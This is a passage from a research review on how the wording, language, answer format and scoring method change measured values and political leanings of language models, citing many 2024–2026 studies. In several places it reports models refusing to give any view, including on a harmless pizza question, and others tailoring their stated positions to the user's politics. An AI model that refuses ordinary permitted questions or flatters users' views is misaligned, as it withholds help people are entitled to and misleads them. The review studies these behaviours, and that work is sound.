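Huang also had the models rate each course of action on numerical scales, which showed how firmly they favoured one side. When a model clearly favoured one side, the two phrasings produced the same verdict. On close calls the verdicts differed, consistently in one direction. This is his most useful finding for other paraphrase tests, because it means the size of a wording effect depends heavily on which questions the researcher picks. GPT-5.4-mini was close to undecided on 17 of the 18 dilemmas, yet its answers barely changed between phrasings, which is good evidence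 of robustness. Gemini 3 Flash was close to undecided on only three, so its small average effect is only weak evidence of robustness.

The same caution applies to the clinical study. In its main experiment, the typical model gave the same recommendation at least nine times in ten on 82% of the cases. Models this consistent would mostly give the same recommendation after a paraphrase, even if wording affected them considerably on close cases.

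### The same questionnaire in three languages

Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026), in *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, gave the Political Compass Test to five models in English, Spanish and French, using the test's official version in each language. They sent each proposition separately so that earlier answers could not influence later ones, and ran the questionnaire four times at a temperature of 0.5.

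All five models scored on the economic left in all three languages, and 14 of the 15 placements were also libertarian. The exception was GPT-3.5 in French, where its economic score was −0.87, compared with −5.65 in English, and its social score was 0.31, compared with −3.87. The newer models shifted less, and often in the opposite direction. GPT-5.2, for instance, scored 1.7 points further left in French than in English.

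The order of the models was less stable than their quadrant. Four or five of the ten pairs of models swapped places between English and another language, depending on the language and the axis. Some of those swaps mean little because the two models scored almost the same in English. GPT-4o and Mistral Large, for example, were 0.06 apart on the social axis.

An official translation can differ from its original, so Levy Yeyati and colleagues repeated the experiment with two other versions of the questionnaire. In one, they kept the English text and translated it into Spanish and French with DeepL. In the other, they reworded the text in all three languages by translating it into German and back. The table shows how much further right each model scored in Spanish than in English on the economic axis.

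| Model | Official versions | New translation | Reworded in every language |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | +2.125 | +2.656 | −0.031 |
| GPT-4o | −0.062 | −0.625 | −1.906 |
| GPT-5.2 | −0.094 | +0.250 | −1.031 |
| Qwen-2.5 | 0.000 | +0.594 | −1.469 |
| Mistral Large | −1.719 | −1.188 | −1.562 |

The new translations changed little. Of the 13 language differences in the whole study that did not depend on a few propositions, 12 kept their sign and remained robust. Rewording had a much larger effect. It removed GPT-3.5's shift to the right in Spanish, and three models that had shown almost no difference now scored clearly further left in Spanish.

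The English answers seem to have changed, rather than the Spanish ones. The second column uses the original English text, and the third uses a reworded version. When the English questionnaire was reworded, four models' economic scores rose by 0.9 to 2.5 points, and four models' Spanish–English differences fell by 0.9 to 2.2. The Spanish–French difference, which doesn't involve English, changed by at most 0.75 for any model and hardly at all for GPT-3.5 (−2.656 before, −2.625 after). A researcher who saw only the official versions would report that GPT-3.5 becomes more right-wing in Spanish, but much of that gap depends on one particular English wording. Some of the English change may have another cause, because Levy Yeyati and colleagues collected the reworded answers in separate sessions and do not attribute the change to wording alone.

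For the newer models, rewording the English questions can change the answers about as much as switching to Spanish. But the large French differences for GPT-3.5 remained after the rewording, at +2.6 on the economic axis and +3.8 on the social axis, which is too large to be explained by the wording of a few phrases.

Levy Yeyati and colleagues also correlated the answers to different versions of the questionnaire, proposition by proposition. Across all models, answers to the official and new translations correlate at 0.946 in Spanish and 0.944 in French. Answers to the official and reworded versions correlate at 0.920 in English, 0.927 in Spanish and 0.944 in French. GPT-3.5 is the least consistent, with correlations of about 0.8 for the reworded versions.

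The correlation can be as high as 0.92 despite moves of up to 2.5 points because it measures whether the same propositions get high and low ratings. If every rating rose by one step, the correlation would still be 1. The economic axis also rests on only 18 propositions, and the five that contributed most to the Spanish–English differences accounted for 57% of the total.

The pattern also changed with the test. On the IDRlabs Political Coordinates Test, GPT-5.2, Qwen-2.5 and Mistral Large all scored further left in Spanish than in English, and GPT-3.5 did not move to the right as it had on the previous test.

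Other studies disagree about how much language matters. Levy Yeyati and colleagues cite Weeber and colleagues (2026), who put 239 statements from voting-advice websites to models in five Western European languages and found very few significant differences. The choice of models may explain part of the disagreement. Weeber and colleagues screened 15 models and kept the six that passed their robustness criteria, which probably removed many models whose answers would have changed for no good reason.

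### Error or adjustment to the speaker's culture

A model may serve its users better if its answers change with the language, although this report has so far treated such changes as measurement errors. People in Cairo and Copenhagen differ on how far a grown daughter should defer to her parents, and a model that gives the same advice in Arabic and Danish may be imposing one society's answer on the other.

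Language is a poor guide to culture. Spanish is the main language of some twenty countries, and French is spoken in Paris, Montreal and Dakar. A model prompted only in Spanish could reasonably infer the speaker's background, but it would often be wrong. The shift in its answers also has to go towards the speakers' actual views, and a questionnaire can show whether it does only if a representative sample of those speakers has answered it too.

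*Decoding Multilingual Moral Preferences* (2024) uses dilemmas about whose life a self-driving car should spare to test whether models' preferences change with the prompt language and whether they reflect the moral views of that language's speakers. The preferences did vary by language, but they deviated from people's, sometimes very strongly. This is evidence against the idea that models adjust to the speakers' views, but it doesn't quite rule it out, because a model's answers can be far from the human answers in every language and still change in the same direction as them when the language changes.

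A design that could separate error from adjustment would need several wordings in each language, so that the researcher knows how far wording alone moves the answers. It would also need survey answers from speakers of both languages to the same questions. For each question, the researcher would then compare two differences:

model's shift = model's score in language B − model's score in language A

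speakers' gap = average score of B's speakers − average score of A's speakers

If a model is adjusting to the culture of each language's speakers, its answers should shift a lot where the speakers' values differ a lot, and in the same direction. Questions on which the two populations agree serve as a control. For example, Americans and Germans value leisure time almost equally, so cultural differences don't explain why a model's answer to that question would move a whole step on the scale between English and German.

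Researchers should also vary the language and the user's stated country independently, because a Mexican who writes in English is still Mexican. A model whose answer changes with the stated country is adjusting to the person. If the answer changes with the language even when the country is known, the same Mexican user gets different advice on family matters in Spanish and in English, which is hard to defend as respect for her culture.

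Some existing results come close to this design. Levy Yeyati and colleagues assigned models Argentine political identities, such as a supporter of the Peronist movement, and the answers still differed between English, Spanish and French. Qwen-2.5 had shown no robust language differences without an assigned identity, but it showed them under four of the five identities, even though language should matter less once the prompt specifies whose views to express. They also cite Helwe and colleagues (2025), who varied the prompt language and an assigned nationality for 15 models. Changing the language spread the models' positions about two and a half times as widely as changing the nationality, whereas a model that adapts to people should respond more to nationality. However, Helwe and colleagues used machine translations, so part of the spread may come from the translated text. The spread alone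 also does not show whether a model moved towards the views of the people who speak the language.

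## Forced choices, neutral options and refusals

Researchers decide whether to offer a neutral answer, such as "no preference", and how to handle replies that pick none of the answers offered. These decisions matter because many models avoid taking a side unless the prompt requires it.

### The Political Compass Test without a forced choice

Röttger and colleagues reviewed 12 earlier studies, ten of which used prompts meant to make the model pick one of the test's four answers. One of the ten described this as giving the model "the freedom to manifest its inherent biases". To find out what models do without this pressure, Röttger and colleagues listed the four options but didn't tell the model to choose one.

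The two versions of Mistral 7B gave valid answers (exactly one option) to 75.8% and 71.0% of the 62 propositions, and the Llama 2 models to between 6.5% and 45.2%. One version of GPT-3.5 gave one valid answer, and the other three GPT models and Zephyr gave none. Earlier studies had tested GPT-3.5 more often than any other model, and all 12 included it, but it almost never chose an option when it wasn't forced to.

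Röttger and colleagues then read 100 of the invalid replies. Of these, 95 included an emphatic statement that the model could not hold an opinion. There were arguments for both sides in 63 replies and for one side in 22, and only six were outright refusals. Since just five replies lacked the disclaimer, at least 17 of the 22 one-sided replies must have included it. A program that discards invalid replies also discards these leanings.

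Next, they added four instructions of increasing force. The mildest was "Only answer with the label." The second also told the model that it had to pick one of the four options. The third added that the user would otherwise lose their job, and the fourth added that the user's grandmother would die as well.

| Model | Response to the four instructions |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 (two versions) | Few or no valid answers, whatever the wording |
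| GPT-3.5 (two versions) | At least 80.6% valid; the older version complied more as the force increased |
| Llama 2 (three sizes) | Complied with the plain instructions but stopped when the prompt mentioned a lost job or a death |
| Zephyr and the newer Mistral 7B | Complied most with the mildest wording |
| The older Mistral 7B | 100% valid under all four |

No single wording works for every model, so a study that uses only one will lose most of its data for some models. The threats may also affect which answer a model picks. The paraphrase results for Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5 in the previous section all come from prompts that mentioned the lost job.

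### Refusals in newer models

These models date from 2023. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, ran a comparable test on six newer ones, but used one open question per topic instead of 62 propositions with listed options. On abortion, the user asked "So should abortion be legal?" and then pressed twice for a direct answer. Two language models classified the replies. Timoneda counted a reply as a refusal if the model gave no view of its own, even if it set out the arguments on both sides. As a control, he asked whether pineapple belongs on pizza, a question with nothing at stake.

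The table shows how often each model refused when the user had revealed nothing about themselves.

| Model | Abortion | Pineapple on pizza |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 100% | 3% |
| Grok 4.3 | 98% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 100% | 90% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 100% | 89% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100% | 97% |

Refusing to take sides is therefore still common, but no longer typical of OpenAI's models. Timoneda concludes from the pizza question that political restraint is a policy, not an inability to give opinions. The evidence is clearest for Claude and Grok, which readily gave an opinion on pizza but almost never on abortion. DeepSeek, Gemma and Mistral usually avoided even the pizza question, although the two classifiers often disagreed about their replies to it. When the user stated a pizza preference first, refusals fell to 6% for DeepSeek and 27% for Gemma, but only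 to 58% for Mistral.

Models that won't give their own opinion may still write in support of one for someone else. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) reports that Grok 4.3 declined to help with 10% of political requests and GPT-5.5 with 1%. In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026), which covers writing tasks on issues in the Swedish election, 1,301 of 146,350 outputs (0.9%) were refusals. Both papers define a refusal more narrowly than Timoneda does, because they don't count a balanced text as one, so part of the gap between their refusal rates and Timoneda's comes from the definition.

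### What happens to the score

A researcher who drops the questions a model does not answer biases its cultural score towards the questions it is willing to answer.

Suppose a survey has ten questions, scored from 0 (least traditional) to 1 (most traditional). A model answers six questions about work and child-rearing, with an average of 0.40, and refuses four about religion and sex. If the researcher drops the refusals, the model scores 0.40. If the researcher treats each refusal as a neutral answer of 0.50, it scores 0.44. Neither figure reveals what the model would have said about religion, on which countries differ widely. If r is the share of questions refused and m is the average of the remaining answers, the full average could lie anywhere between

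lowest possible average = (1 − r) × m

highest possible average = (1 − r) × m + r

In the example, the range runs from 0.24 to 0.64. Its width equals the share of refusals, so if a model refuses more than 11.4% of the questions, the range is wider than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries in Khan and colleagues' data. The real error will usually be smaller than this worst case, but readers can't judge how large it could be unless the refusal rate is published with the score.

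Other fixes have side effects too. One study in Röttger and colleagues' review repeated each question up to ten times until it got a valid answer. If it never got one, it picked an answer at random, which pulls the score towards the centre. Another study asked each question 20 times and took the most common valid answer, but it resolved ties in favour of the most biased answer, which pushes the score away from the centre.

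Timoneda's results show how much can depend on how refusals are counted. In conversations where the user had revealed a view, DeepSeek refused to answer on abortion 76% of the time. When it did answer, it agreed almost completely with strongly conservative users, averaging 0.09 on a scale from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases), and gave liberal answers to the rest. Scoring refusals at 5 makes the same model look moderate. Claude took a position in only 65 of the answers he analysed, and 48 of those went to strongly conservative users. An average of Claude's stated positions would therefore mostly reflect how it responds to strongly conservative users.

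Timoneda also calculated how far each model's answers moved towards the user's side with each step on a five-step scale of user identity. Timoneda then repeated the calculation, scoring every refusal at whichever extreme would change the result most. GPT-5.5's shift of 0.79 points per step could fall no lower than 0.32. DeepSeek's shift of 1.53 could have been anything from −2.04 to 2.76 because so many answers were missing.

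Refusals also vary with the language and the subject. This complicates the comparisons between languages in the previous section, because a model may be scored on different questions in each language. On the Political Compass Test, *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) reports unusable answers in 0.3% to 1.8% of cases in English but high rates in Persian. Using questions from Swiss referendums, *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) found that Gemini refused most often in German, Grok in French and Mistral in Romansh. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (2026) describes a Claude model that refused to estimate Kamala Harris's popularity but not Donald Trump's.

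### Comparing lives with and without a neutral option

A neutral option lets a model give a valid answer without taking sides. *Utility Engineering* (2025) had GPT-4o choose between pairs of outcomes, with no neutral option, and inferred that the model values lives in the United States below lives in China, and lives in China below lives in Pakistan. Khan and colleagues tested how adding a neutral option affected this result.

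Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether it would prefer to save the life of a person from one country or a person from another. They used the same 11 countries as the original analysis, presented every pair of countries in both orders, and repeated each question three times at a temperature of 1.0. One version of the question had a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle, and the other had a four-point scale without that option.

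In this example, Pakistan is option A and the United States is option B. The table gives Pakistan's score, from 0 to 1, for each possible answer.

| Answer | Score on the five-point scale | Score on the four-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly prefer A | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Somewhat prefer A | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| No preference | 0.50 | not available |
| Somewhat prefer B | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Strongly prefer B | 0.00 | 0.00 |

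On the five-point scale, GPT-4o chose "No preference" for every pair, so all 11 countries scored exactly 0.50. On the four-point scale, no single answer can produce 0.50. If the model somewhat prefers Pakistan in both orders, Pakistan scores 0.67 and the United States 0.33. If it somewhat prefers whichever country comes first, counterbalancing gives both countries 0.50.

GPT-4o's answers on the four-point scale ranked some countries noticeably above others, but random answers would also produce a ranking. Eleven countries make 55 pairs, and asking about each pair three times in each order gives 330 answers, 60 of which involve any given country. If the model chose at random between the two "somewhat" answers, the countries' averages would typically differ from 0.50 by about 0.02, and the top and bottom countries would be about 0.07 apart. Only gaps clearly larger than this are evidence of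 a leaning.

The neutral result is harder to attribute to chance, since all 330 answers agreed at a temperature that allows plenty of variation. The meaning of "No preference" is less clear. Both options save one life, so neutrality is the obvious answer for anyone who values people equally. A useful control would offer ten lives against one. If the model still chose "No preference", its neutrality would look like a stock reply to any question that compares lives. Moving the neutral option away from the middle of the scale would also show whether the model chose it for its wording or its position.

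### Artefact or hidden leaning

Khan and colleagues argue that the ranking is an artefact of the format. In their view, a model that values the lives equally still has to name a country, so its choice depends on something irrelevant, such as how often a country's name appears near certain words in the training data. If so, it would be a mistake to report the result as a bias, because a forced choice doesn't show that the model values some lives less than others.

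The opposing view is that neutrality is a surface answer the model learned in training. Developers have good commercial reasons to discourage opinions on abortion or the worth of different nationalities, and Timoneda's comparison of abortion and pizza fits this explanation. So do replies from older models that contained a denial of having opinions, followed by arguments for one side. If a hospital used a model to decide which of two similar patients to treat first, it could not use "no preference" as an answer, and whatever determines the model's answer in a forced-choice test might also determine which patient it picks.

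The two views make different predictions. If the ranking is an artefact, it should change with the way the researcher forces the choice, and it should not predict what the model does elsewhere. If it reflects a leaning, the same countries should come out ahead when the model has to award a single grant to one of two equally needy clinics. The task must not allow the model to split the money or draw lots. (A model that chose to draw lots whenever it could would be showing that its neutrality extends to its actions.)

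Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test in *Mind the Gap*, using general values such as truthfulness and privacy instead of countries. They had 24 models compare 16 values in pairs, once as a forced choice and once with "Equal Preference" and "Depends" as extra answers. They then ranked the same values by the models' choices in 3,000 concrete dilemmas and correlated these rankings with those from the comparisons. A correlation of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relationship. When the models could give neutral answers, they did so between 48% and 100% of the time.

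When both the abstract comparisons and the dilemmas forced a choice, Llama 3.1 405B's preferences in the two had a correlation of about 0.2. Allowing neutral answers in the comparisons alone raised it to about 0.7, and the other models' correlations also rose markedly. This counts against the idea that forced choices reveal preferences that a neutral option hides, because the preferences models expressed when they could stay neutral better predicted their choices in the dilemmas. The 0.7 correlation also means that choices in the dilemmas were far from arbitrary, even though the models could not abstain.

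When Mahajan and colleagues also allowed neutral answers in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models. They excluded neutral answers from the rankings, which left too few answers to rank many models' values reliably, so the drop does not show that those models' answers are contradictory.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested outcomes closer to those Khan and colleagues used, including saving the lives of people of different nationalities. They fitted a ranking to the forced choices of seven recent models and used it to predict choices they had held back. For countries, it predicted an average of 93.4% of these choices correctly. Random choices would not be this predictable, so at least in these models the forced rankings are more than noise.

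Yet the rankings had no detectable effect on the models' work. Zhou and Ackerman asked the models for essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations, and said that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the text won a competition. Judges who did not know which outcome each text was for preferred the text written for a highly ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The judges could detect extra effort, since 76.8% of the time they preferred texts written when the models were explicitly told to try hard.

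This result rules out less than it may seem to, because a person can care which charity gets a prize and still write equally well for either. Effort also doesn't matter to a hospital that uses a model to rank patients. Zhou and Ackerman cite a study by Slama and colleagues (2026) in which models' preferences matched their donation advice and patterns of refusal, but the effects on task performance were mixed or absent. *Value Leakage* (2026) does report that models' persistence in a task leading to a donation depended on who would receive the money, though its figures exclude runs in which a model refused.

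Forced rankings seem more likely to matter when a model makes choices or gives advice than when the only question is how well it does a task. But a ranking from one prompt may not carry over to the next task. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) found that the implied exchange rate between outcomes, such as lives in two regions, typically changed by a factor of about 2.5 when the same choice came up in a different writing task. A hospital would learn more from testing a model on pairs of similar patients than from the model's ranking of countries.

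## Multiple-choice answers against free text

People usually ask a model for advice or help with a draft, and get back several paragraphs. Few ask it to pick from four options. In a free-text test, unlike a multiple-choice one, the model composes an argument, and a person or a second model then decides which position the argument takes so that it can be scored as a survey answer.

Writing a free-text answer and classifying it can each change the result. A model that writes its own answer doesn't choose from a list, so position bias and label bias don't arise, but it can also qualify a claim or argue both sides. The classifier then has to reduce the answer to "agree" or "disagree". Only two of the 12 Political Compass studies that Röttger and colleagues reviewed let models answer freely, and both used classifiers with only those two labels, leaving no category for a text that takes neither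 side.

### The first token and the written reply

Scoring a model only by its first-token probabilities for the option letters works badly when the model is likely to start its answer with something else. Suppose a model has a 92% chance of starting with "As", the opening of "As an AI, I have no opinion", a 5% chance of starting with A, and a 1% chance each for B, C and D. If a researcher rescales the probabilities of the four letters to add up to 100%, option A gets 62.5%, even though a user who asked the same question would nearly always get the disclaimer.

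*My Answer is C* (2024) compared first-token scores with written answers and found that the scores heavily misrepresent what instruction-tuned models write. This mismatch is especially concerning on sensitive topics, where refusals are likely. First-token scores also depended more on the prompt format and showed more selection bias than written answers did. In *Look at the Text*, Mistral was the only tested model whose first token matched its written answer, and the only one for which the two measures were about equally robust.

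Some of the instability in early studies therefore came from what the researchers chose to measure. Reading the written answer doesn't remove all of it, though, since Shen and colleagues found selection bias under every scoring method.

One advantage of token probabilities is that they can distinguish a model that is evenly split every time from one that is certain of opposite answers on different occasions. Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, used them for this reason, but first checked that each model wrote A, B or C, and excluded several smaller models that could not.

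### Agreeing on a list and disagreeing in essays

Röttger and colleagues also had GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B write about the 62 propositions of the Political Compass Test. Ten prompts asked for texts such as a blog post, an opinion piece or a podcast contribution. Each prompt still told the model to take a clear stance by agreeing or disagreeing, so that the texts could be compared with the model's multiple-choice answers. GPT-4 classified the texts.

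| Number of propositions, out of 62 | GPT-3.5 | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly "agree" on the list, mostly "disagree" in writing | 19 | 23 |
| Mostly "disagree" on the list, mostly "agree" in writing | 0 | 0 |
| Contradictory verdicts across the ten multiple-choice prompts | 23 | 14 |
| Contradictory verdicts across the ten writing prompts | 13 | 10 |

Random instability would normally produce some changes in the other direction, so the one-way shift must have a systematic cause. The models may tend to agree with a statement when it appears above a list of options. Huang's results for GPT-5.6-Luna show that such a tendency can exist.

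Language models may also tend to object when they write essays. Two of the researchers labelled 200 of the texts by hand, 158 as disagreeing with the proposition and 32 as agreeing. That share of disagreement seems high for a test with statements from both left and right, though a respondent on the libertarian left would reject many of them anyway.

A third possibility is that essays leave more room to object to the wording. Many of the propositions are absolute, such as "all authority should be questioned". With multiple-choice answers, a model that mostly agrees can pick "agree" instead of "strongly agree". In an essay, it may spend several paragraphs explaining why "all" goes too far, and a classifier will reasonably count that as disagreement.

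Asking for an essay on each statement and another on its negation would help separate these explanations. A model with a position on the issue should argue for one and against the other, while a model that habitually objects would argue against both. The prompts also differed in that only the multiple-choice versions included the threat of a lost job.

The one-way pattern also affects the political interpretation. Röttger and colleagues report that both models generally moved towards right-wing and libertarian positions when they wrote freely. On the economic axis, 66.6% of GPT-3.5's changes and 70.0% of Mistral's went from left to right. But if every change was from agreeing to disagreeing, its political direction depended entirely on the statement. A model that stops agreeing with a left-wing statement moves right on the test, even if it only objects to the word "all". The economic shift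 is therefore weak evidence that either model argues for right-wing policies when it writes.

### Free text and a population's answers

Users mostly see free text, so it seems the better guide to what they will read. It may also be closer to what people in a given country believe, since Kabir, Abrar and Ananiadou (2025) conclude in *Break the Checkbox* that models' answers match a population's more closely when the response is not forced.

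Researchers gave GPT-4o, GPT-4, Llama 3.3, Mistral Large 2 and DeepSeek-R1 the ten World Values Survey questions used for the Inglehart-Welzel map. Each prompt told the model to answer as a married, well-educated 52-year-old man from Berlin, Dhaka or New York, so the results concern how models respond to an assigned persona, not the values they express by default. The questions came in four versions. One used the original answer scale, and another reversed it. The other two turned the question into a statement and asked for an opinion, adding either "Take a clear stance" or "Feel free to express yourself." GPT-4o then converted the free-text responses into survey answers.

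One of their two scores counts exact matches with the country's answer. The other gives partial credit, which on a graded scale is

credit = 1 − |model's answer − country's answer| / (number of options − 1)

The table shows the averages of their English-language results over the five models and three countries.

| Format | Exact matches | Partial credit |
|---|---|---|
| Original scale | 43.3% | 66.8% |
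| Reversed scale | 35.3% | 66.3% |
| Free text, clear stance | 37.3% | 68.9% |
| Free text, unconstrained | 40.0% | 70.3% |

Unconstrained text answers scored 3.4 points higher than answers on the original scale for partial credit, but 3.3 points lower for exact matches. That is five fewer exact matches out of 150 answers (ten questions for each of 15 combinations of model and country). Reversing the scale led to 12 fewer exact matches.

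Kabir and colleagues emphasise that, in English, the original scale produced the most exact matches in only a third of the 15 combinations. This is less damaging than it sounds, because each of the four formats would come first about a quarter of the time if format made no difference.

Free text may also earn partial credit by being vague. The classifier will probably place a hedged text near the middle of the scale. On a ten-point scale, a 5 is never more than five steps off, so it always scores at least 0.44, while a 10 can be nine steps off and score 0.

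The German-language results support their conclusion much better. When the models answered in German as the man from Berlin, average partial credit rose from 63.4% on the original scale to 79.3% in unconstrained text. Partial credit rose for all five models, and exact matches rose from 34% to 40%. The Bengali results are harder to use because three of the four columns for Bangladesh repeat the English figures, shifted by one column, which looks like an error in the published table.

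Small differences between the two free-text prompts also affected the scores. For Germany in English, partial credit was 60.4% when the prompt instructed the model to take a clear stance and 72.4% when it instructed the model to express itself freely. Changing that one sentence shifted the score by 12 percentage points, more than three times as much as the overall switch from the original scale to unconstrained text.

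The free-text versions also changed the meaning of the questions. The survey asks how justifiable abortion is, from 1 to 10. The statement version is "Abortion is always justifiable", and a text that rejects "always" could fit any answer from 1 to 9. Kabir and colleagues also used Hofstede's 24 questions, one of which asks how important it is to have pleasant colleagues. They turned that question into a statement about how important pleasant colleagues are "for the Germans". A model can respond to the statement from its knowledge of Germany, without expressing its own preference or that of the man it is playing.

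### The same situation in three forms

*STONIC* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) keeps the situation fixed and changes the task. The study covers 35 configurations of open-weight models, 20 trained to follow instructions and 15 not, and uses 5,144 situations from four existing collections. For each situation, a model rated ready-made responses one at a time, from "not like me at all" to "very much like me", chose between pairs of responses in both orders, and wrote a short answer of its own.

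In one situation, GLM-4.7 rated a response about personal growth and building a support network highest. When it had to choose between responses, it picked a different one in both orders of the options. When it wrote its own answer, it recommended a divorce lawyer and a plan for regaining control.

The researchers compared the three forms across thousands of situations, using software that scores each text on Schwartz's ten basic values. The scores produce a ranking of the values for each model in each form. The models also filled in the 40-item Portrait Values Questionnaire.

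| Forms compared | Configurations | Median rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings and choices | 17 | 0.73 |
| Choices and free text | 23 | 0.50 |
| Ratings and free text | 18 | 0.44 |
| Questionnaire and free text | 14 | 0.04 |

The last correlation, 0.0367 before rounding, ranges from −0.18 to 0.46 across the 14 configurations. The questionnaire's portraits and the situations have no items in common, and Chetvergov and colleagues call the result expected. The correlation alone therefore does not show that a questionnaire reveals almost nothing about the values a model expresses when it writes.

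Their published averages allow a rough check on whether free text is to blame. If the ten values are ranked by their average score in each form, the questionnaire correlates at about 0.15 with free text and about 0.10 with the ratings. Conformity comes ninth in the questionnaire, first in the ratings and third in free text. Since the ratings involve no writing by the model, the questionnaire's poor match with free text may have more to do with its different subject matter than with the written format. (The averages cover slightly different sets of models, and the ratings also depend on software to decide which values each ready-made response expresses.)

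The correlation of 0.44 between ratings and free text is therefore a fairer estimate of the format's effect, since both concern the same situations. It is moderate, and clearly below the 0.73 between ratings and choices.

A stricter test compared each model's written answer with its ratings in the same situation and in a random one. The written answers matched the same-situation ratings only slightly better, by a median of 0.07 on a scale where identical value profiles score 1. For ratings and choices, the same advantage ranged from 0.44 to 0.87. The researchers don't treat the free-text result as established, because their main scoring software found no values in nearly half of the written answers. Some of the gap between what models rated highly and what they wrote could therefore come from the software missing values expressed in the text.

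Two other results don't depend on a value classifier. In the ten configurations that met all of the researchers' criteria, the models typically chose the response they had rated higher about 73% of the time, with ties counted as half. When the models had to choose between their own earlier answer and a ready-made one, they preferred their own in all 17 configurations with enough data. The median preference was 0.79, on a scale from −1 (never choosing their own) to 1 (always choosing it in both orders). This shows some consistency between what the models write and what they choose, but they may simply favour their own phrasing, since they often preferred their own answer even when its values no longer matched those in their ratings.

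### Evidence of consistency in larger models

Moore and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion, finding that models were relatively consistent between yes-or-no answers and free text, as they were across paraphrases and translations. They used GPT-4 to write over 8,000 questions, including translations, on topics such as euthanasia, women's rights and Thanksgiving. They asked GPT-4o and several open models with 34 to 70 billion parameters to answer yes or no, and also to "give me arguments about the following question". They then used Llama 3 to classify which answer each text favoured.

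| Study | Models | Free text | What counts as a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Röttger and colleagues | GPT-3.5, Mistral 7B | Opinion pieces on provocative statements | The majority verdict reverses |
| Moore and colleagues | GPT-4o, open models from 34 billion parameters | Arguments about questions on many topics | Average distance between probabilities |
| Chetvergov and colleagues | Open-weight models, up to 35 billion parameters | Advice in a described situation | The ranking of ten values differs |

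The difference in measures alone could produce much of the disagreement. Moore and colleagues used a variant of the Jensen-Shannon measure that scores a complete reversal between two answers at about 0.46. If a model's support for euthanasia falls from 55% to 45%, its preferred answer changes, but the shift scores less than a tenth of that maximum. In a count of reversed verdicts, the same shift counts as much as a move from certain support to certain opposition.

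Consistency also depends on the topic. Llama 3's score for inconsistency between related questions was close to zero on women's rights but about 0.4, near the maximum, on euthanasia. The same model can therefore look stable or unstable depending on the mix of topics in a test.

A tendency to agree with whatever the question proposes could have made models look more consistent on uncontroversial topics. "Yes" meant support for the topic in about 94% of the uncontroversial American questions, but in only 65% of the controversial ones. A model that always said yes would therefore look highly consistent on an uncontroversial topic such as national parks. Untuned models were more consistent than tuned ones, but a model that gives every answer a probability of 50% is perfectly consistent on this measure without favouring any answer.

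The writing task also asked for arguments about a question, which doesn't push a model to attack a statement the way an opinion piece might. In the main comparison, the classifier had to pick "supports" or "opposes", so even a balanced text received one of those labels.

Larger models probably explain part of the difference, but the comparison can't show how much because Moore and colleagues excluded small models from their main results. Even in their own figures, free text does slightly worse. Yi and a Japanese model from Stability AI were 27% and 57% more consistent within a topic when they answered multiple-choice questions than when they wrote free text. Llama 2 was the exception, at 20% less consistent.

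The value rankings can also change while the position stays the same. Two texts from a model might both support euthanasia, one on grounds of personal freedom and the other on grounds of compassion. Moore and colleagues would find no change, whereas Chetvergov and colleagues could find a large one. A ministry auditing advice on family matters may care about both the position and the values, since the reasons can matter to a user as much as the recommendation.

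### Errors by the classifier

A model's position can also seem to change between formats because the classifier misread its text. Suppose there are only two positions, and let f be the true flip rate between the formats and e the chance that the classifier assigns the wrong position. If the errors are unrelated to the flips, then

apparent flip rate = f × (1 − e) + (1 − f) × e

With a 5% error rate, a model that never changes its position appears to change it on 5% of the questions, and a true flip rate of 10% appears as 14%. Errors matter most when the true flip rate is low, which is when a researcher wants to claim that a model is stable. If the errors mostly go in one direction, they also create a level shift.

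Classifiers are fairly accurate at labelling the position a text takes on a stated proposition. In the sample that Röttger and colleagues checked, GPT-4 matched the human labels on 99% of Mistral's texts and all of GPT-3.5's, so labelling errors cannot explain 19 or 23 reversals. Kabir and colleagues found that GPT-4o's labels were 95.7% accurate on 200 texts. Because GPT-4o was also one of the models under test, they compared its labels with those of Claude Sonnet 3.7 on 100 texts. Cohen's kappa was 0.81, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Moore and colleagues had less explicit texts, and agreement between three classifiers was about 0.7 on a related measure.

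Deciding which values a free-text answer expresses is much harder than scoring a multiple-choice answer, even for people. Chetvergov and colleagues had three annotators label 200 of the free-text answers, and their agreement was only about 0.4. The researchers also ran five scoring programs on the models' free-text answers. One program found at least one value in 53% of the answers, and the other four did in 96% or 97%. One program found several values in 96% of the answers, and another did in 0.3%.

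These differences can reverse a conclusion about which values a model expresses most strongly. Universalism, Schwartz's term for concern for all people and for nature, ranked ninth of ten under the main scoring program and among the top three under another. The main program subtracts opposition to a value from support for it, while the other only detects whether the value is present, so neither ranking is necessarily wrong.

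Researchers can estimate how much of an apparent format effect comes from random variation in the writing or from classifier error by having the model write two texts from the same prompt and classifying both. The format hasn't changed, so any difference in position between the texts comes from one or both of these sources. Labelling a sample of the texts by hand would separate the two.

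## The task, role and reasoning around the question

A value question often comes up inside a task, such as comparing job applications or drafting an article. That task is the question's deployment context. Researchers can keep the question the same and change the task, the role they give the model, or whether the model reasons before it answers.

### Rating cover letters

Khan and colleagues built a hiring test from 813 cover letters for technology jobs. GPT-4o rewrote each letter twice, once for each pole of one of Hofstede's six dimensions (individualist and collectivist, for example), with instructions to keep the content and length. The researchers randomly picked 100 letters for each dimension, 600 pairs in all, and gave the pairs to the five models from their survey test.

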